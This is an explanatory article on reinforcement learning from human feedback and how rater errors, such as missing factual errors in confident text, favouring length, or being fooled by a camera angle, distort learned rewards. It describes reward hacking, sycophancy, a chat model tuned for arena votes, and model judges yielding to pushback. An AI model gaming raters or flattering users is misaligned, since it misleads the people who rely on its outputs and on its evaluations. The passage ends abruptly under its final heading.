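# Errors in human feedback: how raters fooled by appearances distort the rewards that AI systems are trained on

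## How human judgement becomes a reward, and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. People known as raters compare outputs and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that this model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a natural-looking movement. Raters can judge only by what they see and have time to check. If a bad output looks good to them, training rewards it and the system produces more like it.

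OpenAI described an early case in *Learning from human preferences* (June 2017), a post about joint work with DeepMind. The developers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and raters judged its attempts from video. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only seemed to be grasping it. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues attributed the failure to showing raters a three-dimensional scene in flat renderings, where a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could estimate depth.

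### From a pair of clips to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, described the method in full. A policy (the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing actions or outputs) acts in a simulator or a video game. The software shows a rater two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the rater chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The recorded choice is a preference label. Most raters were contractors, who had a task description of one or two sentences and spent three to five seconds on an average pair.

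People can give labels of this kind quickly, and the labels work surprisingly well when the clip shows what matters. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of them, which took one person less than an hour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained on 700 labels performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward function. Human labels worked less well on the Atari game Qbert, where the policy never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge.

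With language models the clips become two answers to the same prompt, and the rest carries over. The developers fit a reward model, which takes an output and returns a single number, so that its numbers account for the labels. The usual link between numbers and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

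$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The inverse formula, $r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, converts an observed share of votes $p$ for A into a reward gap. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, averaged over all labels. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because only differences count. The formula also has no term for correctness, so the reward model is fitted only to which output the rater picked.

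Then comes the training of the policy. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Most implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

for prompts $x$ and outputs $y$. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the log of how much more probable the trained policy $\pi$ makes them than the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ did. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of drift. Developers charge it because a reward model is reliable only for outputs resembling the ones raters compared. Without the penalty, Casper and colleagues note, language models under this kind of training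 often end up producing nonsense that scores well.

Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to use the same reward model. The system samples $n$ outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Researchers like it because the drift is known exactly. It equals $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, or about 6 for a thousand samples.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes it as the dominant method for tuning models to preferences, alongside a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where the result can be checked. The newer method leaves raters with somewhat less to judge, but it does little for work that can't be checked this way, such as essays or advice.

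### True quality, human rating and learned reward

The robot hand example makes it easy to distinguish three quantities that are usually correlated. True quality is how good an output is by the standard the developers intend, in this case whether the fingers hold the object. The human rating is how good a rater judges the output to be with the information and time available, in this case whether the fingers seem to hold the object. The learned reward is the reward model's score, which is all that training maximises. Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward used in training and the true quality it stands for. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the learned reward without raising true quality.

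Learned reward can differ from true quality for two reasons. The reward model may mispredict the rater's judgement (prediction error), or the rater may misjudge the output (rater error). Both can lead to similar behaviour in the trained model. If a model writes overlong answers, its raters may have preferred length. Alternatively, the raters may have judged sensibly, but length correlated with quality in the reward model's training data and the reward model extended the pattern too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this second possibility as an illustration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

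Their paper is the standard measurement of prediction error. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, they trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then they optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the score being optimised went on climbing. For best-of-n selection the gold score followed

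$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and declines from there. Larger reward models pushed the decline back, and so in general did more labels. Dropping the separate reward model is no escape, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in methods that train the policy directly on preference labels.

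*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the drift allowed. Because of the logarithm, extra labels help only slowly. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 22%, provided $K$ is larger than $\log M$. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

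In both studies the labeller cannot be wrong, because the gold model's scores are the standard of quality. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They also note that labellers may choose options that only appear to match their intent, and give the robot hand as an example. Rater error remains even when the reward model predicts its raters perfectly, so the usual remedies for prediction error do not correct it. Collecting fresh labels as the policy changes, for instance, keeps the reward model accurate on new kinds of output, but fresh labels from the same raters watching through the same camera would have favoured the same misplaced hand.

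### Random and systematic error

How much damage rater error does depends less on its size than on its pattern. Two invented examples show why.

Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer the better of two answers. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in favour of the better answer. If slips and boredom flip a fifth of all labels at random, the observed share becomes $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, and the inferred gap falls to $\ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. The gap is about half as large, but the reward model still ranks the answers correctly. Random flipping at any rate below one half shrinks the gap without changing the ranking, because it moves the share towards 50% without crossing it. If the developers know the rate, they can recover the original share by calculating $(0.74 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9$.

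Christiano and colleagues made such an allowance by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the better clip is obvious. Aouad and colleagues reach a compatible theoretical result, in which Bradley-Terry noise in the labels changes the constant in their guarantee but not the growth law.

For the other example, suppose that 60% of raters prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one because it reads better and they have no time to check it. No labels are flipped. The inferred reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ in favour of the wrong answer. With 100 raters, chance could put the observed share anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so a developer might still hope the result is a fluke. With 10,000 raters, the range narrows to between 59% and 61%, so the extra labels make the wrong ranking look more certain.

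The mistakes in this second example are systematic. They depend on how polished the output is, so they do not average out. Casper and colleagues give a case in which simply failing to notice an action's value has the same result. Suppose action A always has a value of 1, and raters always recognise it. Action B has a value of 10, but raters notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise take its value to be 0. Comparisons then favour A by 60 to 40, although the value raters recognise in B still averages 4, compared with 1 for A.

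Even a small bias in raters' choices can affect the reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns the effect of raters' own condition on their labels, considers a shift in preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12 between outputs that should have tied. The paper argues that a reward model will probably learn such a shift, since it points in a consistent direction and can be common to raters who work under the same conditions. Real labels contain both consistent and random errors, and some prompts produce more errors than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

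### What optimisation does with the error

Optimisation makes a seemingly mild bias, such as a 60 to 40 split, much worse. Suppose the policy gives the polished wrong answer 5% of the time and a plain correct answer the other 95%, and the reward model has learned the 0.41 gap exactly. Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring answer, so the wrong answer wins whenever it appears among the samples. That happens 56% of the time with 16 samples and 96% of the time with 64. The result depends only on the sign of the gap, not its size. Random flipping is therefore comparatively harmless, since selection picks the correct answer as reliably with a gap of 1.05 in the right direction as with a gap of 2.20.

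Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty is gentler, and the size of the reward does matter here. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales. This raises the wrong answer's probability from 5% to about 7% at $\lambda = 1$, and to 75% at $\lambda = 0.1$. The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, so a developer who sets it high enough to suppress the polished wrong answer also gives up much of the improvement intended from training. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted much like stopping the training early, though they caution that this finding may depend on their settings.

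The harm from error in the reward depends on how the error is distributed and whether it is independent of true quality. If the learned reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for high reward wastes some effort on the noise but still raises true quality on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) includes a simulation with normally distributed error in which true quality kept rising as the number of samples went from 1 to 65,536. The same paper argues that the drift penalty fails to prevent the harm when error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge overestimates are rare but not negligible. Rater error of the robot-hand kind breaks the independence assumption, because the overestimate accompanies the failure. A wrong but polished answer gets its high score from the same polish that hides the mistake.

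A policy can learn to fool raters without intending to deceive anyone. OpenAI's post describes policies that "trick the evaluators", which fits how the video looks but is misleading about the mechanism. The policy began with random actions. Some of them happened to put the hand in the camera's line of sight, raters preferred those clips, the reward model learned to score similar positions highly, and training made them more frequent. The policy did not need any representation of a camera or a person watching. Gao and colleagues treat a policy that actively manipulates its reward as a separate case, and they judged the models in their own 2022 experiments too weak to do this. The ordinary process needs variation among outputs and ratings that are biased in one direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the corresponding point for language models, where in an idealised setting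 the sign of the raters' bias determines the direction in which training moves the policy.

Casper and colleagues made the general claim in 2023, under the heading "Humans can be misled, so their evaluations can be gamed". Because a reward model learns from approval, they argued, a policy can exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate as good. They classed this as a fundamental limitation, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. They classed the restricted view that misled the robot hand's raters as tractable, and the white lines support that judgement, at least in that case. Their evidence on language models was thinner. They cited models that sounded confident while wrong, and signs that confidence earns better ratings, but they wrote that it was still unclear how much RLHF contributes to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the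 user at the expense of accuracy.

They also noticed that developers commonly judge a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to rate the results, so the test uses the same signal as the training. If OpenAI's developers had relied on their raters' scores from the original camera angle, the hand would have passed the test.

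## Confident wording and missed factual errors

The raters who preferred a polished wrong answer by 60 to 40 were invented. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested real raters for this kind of bias. They asked which errors lower an output's overall score, and whether a confident tone hides errors even from people looking for them.

### Which errors lower the score

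The first experiment used a total of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group scored the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The experiment produced 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

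Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowers the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

Agreement figures suggest that raters miss factual errors, rather than noticing them and not minding much. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers reached 0.94 for refusals and only 0.64 for factual errors. A refusal is obvious, but finding a factual error usually means looking something up. The instructions told raters to use Google or Wikipedia, but they had little time to do so. The job paid 60 pence per pair of outputs and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two texts for every type of error.

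These raters were paying attention. As an attention check, some pairs included an output that the same model had written for a different prompt, and raters scored it lower more than 97% of the time. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), by comparison, only 24% of crowdworkers passed a check that was meant to be simple and visible. Yet Hosking's raters also marked the misplaced outputs as less factual, although showing a text with the wrong prompt does not change whether it is true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters' first impressions influence how they judge each type of error.

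### Varying the tone

The second experiment used prompts with added instructions. One told the model to answer cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Another asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer. Two more asked for simple language and complex language, respectively, and a baseline had no added instruction. Crowdworkers again checked the 1,500 outputs for errors, without seeing the instructions.

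The instructions might have changed how many errors the models really made. The researchers therefore annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves and treated their careful labels as an estimate of the true rate. The table gives the share of outputs marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
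| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive text, where the authors found the most. Even if every error they reported was real, crowdworkers caught a little over half of the errors in cautious text, about a fifth in the baseline and less than a tenth in assertive text. The pattern was similar for misstatements of the source material. Complex language had no clear effect of this kind, since crowdworkers reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex text.

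The expert annotation is the weakest part of the design. The "experts" were authors who knew the hypothesis and could usually recognize an assertive text by reading it, so they may have searched such texts harder for errors. Each condition also had only about 60 examples (300 across five conditions). The published rates match 14 errors in 57 assertive outputs, 12 in 59 baseline outputs and 6 in 48 cautious ones. By a rough calculation from those counts, the gap between crowdworkers and experts is 17 percentage points wider for assertive text than for cautious text, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The 6-point difference between assertive and baseline text could easily be due to chance.

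The crowdworkers' own figures are more reliable, because each condition had about 300 outputs before refusals were removed. The error rate they reported was more than two thirds lower for assertive text than for cautious text, although the authors' labels suggest that assertive text contained more errors. The instructions did change the true error rate, as the authors had feared, because cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers should therefore have reported fewer errors in cautious text, but they reported more.

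The comparison excludes refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of outputs under the cautious instruction. Hosking and colleagues say that including them does not significantly change the conclusions.

The models date from 2023, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The finding about raters may hold for longer, but it needs to be tested with newer models and a firmer standard of truth. One way to set that standard is to plant known errors. *DeepFact* (2026) describes an audit in which PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written research reports, including claims the researchers had altered to make them false. It presents the audit as evidence that even expert verification is unreliable.

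### From tone to score to training

One way tone could raise a score is by making raters miss errors. Raters' judgements of assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and their judgements of complexity at 0.53. The first correlation is high, but it does not establish causation. Quality may affect tone, if models state good answers plainly and hedge poor ones. Alternatively, raters may describe an answer as assertive because they like it. This is quite likely, because the question asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a persuasive answer is close to a good one.

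The hidden instructions provide better evidence because they were written to change the tone. Assertive outputs scored slightly higher than the baseline, and cautious ones scored worst. But the cautious instruction also changed the length of the outputs and how often the model answered, so some of the penalty was probably deserved.

Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. At the same quality score, Llama 2 was more assertive. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raised assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is weak because the two models also differ in size, data and developer. Two of the three authors also worked at Cohere, which developed the less assertive model.

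### Length and formatting in public votes

Confident wording is hard to measure across a large set of votes, but length and formatting can be counted. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a public website where visitors give two anonymous models the same prompt and vote for the better answer. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. The votes are relevant to the earlier question of whether overlong answers come from raters' preferences or from the reward model's mistakes about those preferences.

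In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to that model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is each model's strength and $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers. For length, the difference is $(\ell_A - \ell_B)/(\ell_A + \ell_B)$, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. The coefficients $\gamma$ measure how strongly votes follow each feature when the models' identities are held fixed.

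Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. If two models were equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were all about 0.03 or lower. Even so, adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most frontier models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LMArena later reported in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* that its style coefficients had been fairly stable over time.

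Length coefficients vary from site to site. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on questions about scientific literature, reports 0.141 and cites 0.33 for Search Arena, where the models can search the web. The largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), uses 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After adjusting for formatting, length and language together, it found that a one-standard-deviation difference in length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 16.8% for varied vocabulary.

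These effects are small for any single vote. An 11% rise in odds raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.6%, close to the shift from 50% to 53% discussed earlier. Across a whole ranking they add up, and the joint adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. In the joint model, the effect of bold text was 15.8% when people voted after one question, but only 3.1% when they voted after a longer conversation. People who read more may rely less on layout. However, users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

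In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same base model, and people then voted on which model's answers were better. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its win rate rose from 57% when the lengths were similar to 81% when one answer was more than 6.7 times as long. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it, but nobody told the agents that length had affected the votes.

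The lowest-rated model changed most. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its rating deficit against NVIDIA's own version of the model shrank from 207 points to 35, even after adjustment for style. Part of this change was probably a real improvement, because a fifth of its earlier answers had been shorter than 150 characters. But benchmark scores barely moved across the ten models, and their changes had no clear relation to changes in human ratings. Shorter answers could also do well. For the model trained by GPT-6 Astra, the median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305, and the model stayed level with NVIDIA's version.

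### The Llama 4 entry

Developers also use Arena rankings as advertising, which gives them a reason to train for votes directly. When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, its launch text, reproduced by Willison (2025), gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which was not the version Meta had released. Three days later, in a statement Willison quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, promised to add the released version and changed its policies.

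The experimental version of Meta's Maverick model had ranked second. The Decoder reported that it fell to fifth with style control. Neowin reported that the released version then placed below rivals that were months old, and it ranked 32nd according to a user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its results.

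Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only part of the experimental version's advantage, and tone and emoji may explain more of it. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added both to the style adjustment, and the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in the ranking while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers had a 64% win rate against neutral ones on Arena. The rest of the advantage could come from other surface features or from a real difference in conversational quality, and the rankings cannot separate the two.

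### Error or taste

A preference for a style is an error if the voter would drop it on learning the facts, and a taste if the voter wants the style for its own sake. The assertiveness result is an error by that test, because the crowdworkers were answering a question about facts. Some model judges (language models used in place of human raters) may have a similar bias. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven of them all scored hedged interview answers lower than confident ones.

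*Search Arena* (2025) reports that irrelevant citations swayed voters almost as much as citations that supported the claim they were attached to, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Nearly all of the effect of irrelevant citations is probably rater error. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, so voters did not reliably penalize them.

Raters do not always miss such errors. SciArena's voters preferred correctly attributed citations, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that people penalise answers whose inline citations do not match the reference list. Raters can see that kind of mismatch on the page, but they have to open a source to judge whether it supports a claim.

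Other preferences are legitimate. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which the site attributes to people sometimes asking a chatbot to insult them. On Compar:IA, answers with code blocks did better on programming requests and worse on writing tasks. Readers in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had restyled, especially for clarity, which is part of what makes an explanation good.

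Friendliness may matter less than the arena votes suggest. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one and found no significant difference in helpfulness or preference ratings. However, a separate group of participants rated each chatbot, and tone may stand out more when people compare two answers side by side.

The effects of length and formatting are the hardest to separate into quality and appearance. On Compar:IA, extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones, as one would expect if voters wanted complete answers but no further length. Bold text raised the odds by 29.1% before Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for which model wrote the answer, and by 11.0% afterwards. Much of the raw effect therefore reflects differences between models, which may include differences in quality.

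Adjusting for style did not bring the ranking closer to tests of capability, as it should have if style were only a distraction. The rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure built from many benchmarks, fell from 0.72 to 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and to 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks compared, though none of the differences was statistically clear. Some individual changes still look like corrections. On the live site in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first, but Epoch's index had no matching entry to check this against.

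So nearly all of the influence of irrelevant citations on voters looks like error, but there is no defensible estimate of what percentage of the influence of length and formatting is error. Getting one would take an experiment that shows voters the same content in different presentations. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment.

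## How many preference labels are wrong or unstable, and what that does to a reward model

Few preference datasets include correct answers to check the labels against, so developers often judge labels by how often raters agree. But raters disagree for several reasons. Some make slips, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. Careful raters can have different tastes, with one preferring a short answer and another a thorough one. Others have no stable preference and would choose differently on another day. Shared mistakes barely affect the disagreement rate, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other.

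Suppose every pair of answers has a correct choice, and two raters each miss it 10% of the time, independently. They agree on 82% of pairs ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). If both are instead fooled by the same polished wrong answers in 10% of pairs, and make no other mistakes, they agree on every pair. The labels are equally inaccurate in both cases, but only independent errors lower agreement and average out over many labels.

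### What raters disagree about

Two people who judge the same pair of answers typically agree between 60% and 75% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of crowdworker comparisons. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, reports an average of 67% among raters with university degrees. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports 72% for comparisons of chat models, counting half an agreement when only one of the two raters called a tie. Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students agreed 70% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 86% of the time about which was less harmful.

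If every pair had a correct choice and raters erred independently, 63% agreement would mean that each rater was wrong about a quarter of the time. Wu puts the underlying noise in HH-RLHF at 10–15%, without showing a calculation. But many pairs have no single correct choice. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which at least three people labelled each pair. Raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

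The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and unclear prompts in about a fifth of each. Factual errors or broken outputs played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. The three people who did the sorting reached only moderate agreement.

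Standard reward models predict a clear preference even when raters are divided like this. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the majority votes in MultiPref. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, it gave its higher-scoring answer an average 66% chance of winning, compared with 79% on pairs where no one opposed the majority. Training on every rater's label instead lowered these figures to 58% and 67%.

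Software can also look for wrong labels, but the results are hard to interpret. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* used a program called Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five datasets, including 1.4% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The paper does not check the flags against an independent standard. It also counts 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so the program apparently assessed each answer separately. A decent answer that lost to a better one could then look mislabelled.

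In simulated tasks, researchers can compare human labels with a true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) did this for two datasets from the "pen" task, and the labels contradicted the reward 60% and 55% of the time. Random errors alone would produce contradictions at most 50% of the time on average, so either the raters consistently favoured something the reward formula did not measure, or the samples were small enough for chance to explain the excess.

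Shared mistakes are much harder to find when there is no true reward to compare labels against. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that shared working conditions may bias raters in the same way. Checks based on agreement between raters would not detect such a bias. So far, there is no data to support this hypothesis.

### Three psychiatrists

If raters disagreed mainly because they were ignorant or careless, experts should agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 responses from four language models to invented mental health messages. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, the psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

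The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between responses. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and under conventional guidelines anything below 0.40 is poor.

The lowest figure was for how clearly a response explained the limits of an AI system. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and said in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 responses that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2. The two experts applied different standards, so rating more carefully or adding more raters would not settle which score was right.

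Disagreement was also greater where mistakes could do more harm. Scores differed by an average of 0.60 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on responses about ADHD. According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but scores differed marginally more on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations than on those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts.

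The intraclass correlations probably understate how much these experts would agree as RLHF raters. This version of the measure counts one rater's being stricter throughout as disagreement, but that strictness cancels out when the rater compares two answers. The measure also tends to be low when the items are similar in quality, and the experts' average scores all lay between 3.6 and 4.2. The paper's description of C as consistently severe is also doubtful, because the paper treats C's high scores on the harm factors as further severity even though it describes 5 as the best score on every factor. Still, the reasons given in the interviews for the largest gap are ones a careful expert could hold.

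### Asking the same person again

If raters disagree because their tastes differ, each rater's own choices should at least stay the same over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to stored memories about them and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice more often when they had first found one answer much better (74%) than when they had found it slightly better (59%), although with so few comparisons the difference may be chance. The 32% of choices that changed include switches to "about the same", so outright reversals may have been rarer.

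This is about as often as two different people agree in the datasets above. If each choice is a random draw from the same unstable preference, two people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time. Instability could therefore explain much of the disagreement that looks like a difference in taste. Datasets in which each person judges a pair only once cannot separate instability from differences in taste.

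Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets with scales of up to 100 points. In PRISM, people rate chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers paired ratings that the same person gave to very similar material, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20% unless a few consistent people supplied most of the pairs, so the overall rate is the safer figure.

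In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the rater saw the same prompt and answer each time. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference. In 14 others, they thought the rater had formed one on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54. These are interpretations, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking.

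Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to an equivalent request in different technical language. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. This gap is a difference between the two groups, although the abstract presents it as the effect of removing inconsistent raters. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent raters really are more lenient, averaging across raters will not cancel out their effect. But part of the link could come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has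 little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

### Secretly swapped choices

Wu tested how firmly people hold their preferences by secretly swapping their choices. The method comes from psychology experiments in which people chose between faces and usually didn't notice when the experimenters switched their choice. Wu had 50 online participants each compare 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the pairs, participants saw a new page with the answer they had chosen and were asked to explain why. On four of those ten pages, Wu showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that said it was the participant's choice.

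Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% is the share of swaps that went undetected, not the share of choices that were wrong. The swaps happened after participants had chosen, and the experiment didn't test whether their choices were right. The figure also overstates how often people adopted the swapped choice, because a swap counted as detected only if the written reason explicitly mentioned it. Among the undetected swaps, the reason matched the participant's original choice in 69 cases and was too vague to match either answer in 71. It matched the swapped answer in the other 42, or 21% of all swaps, and these are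 the clearest examples of a changed preference. Nine people who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

The two options in many of the pairs may also have been similar in quality, since participants' choices matched the dataset's own labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Ordinary annotation involves no swaps, so the result applies only indirectly to RLHF. It suggests that many labels record only a slight preference, and that a sensible written reason for a choice is weak evidence of a strong preference.

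Wu gave 15 language models a similar test as judges. Each model chose between two answers and explained why, then received a calmly worded message falsely stating that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

The models could catch the error by checking their own earlier explanations. When Wu had them give only a choice, with no explanation, four models accepted the error significantly more often (DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%), but six still caught almost every error. Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message correctly named the model's choice but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time. A judge that scores each pair once never receives such a message, so these results are weak evidence about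 the accuracy of its first verdict.

### Flipping labels on purpose

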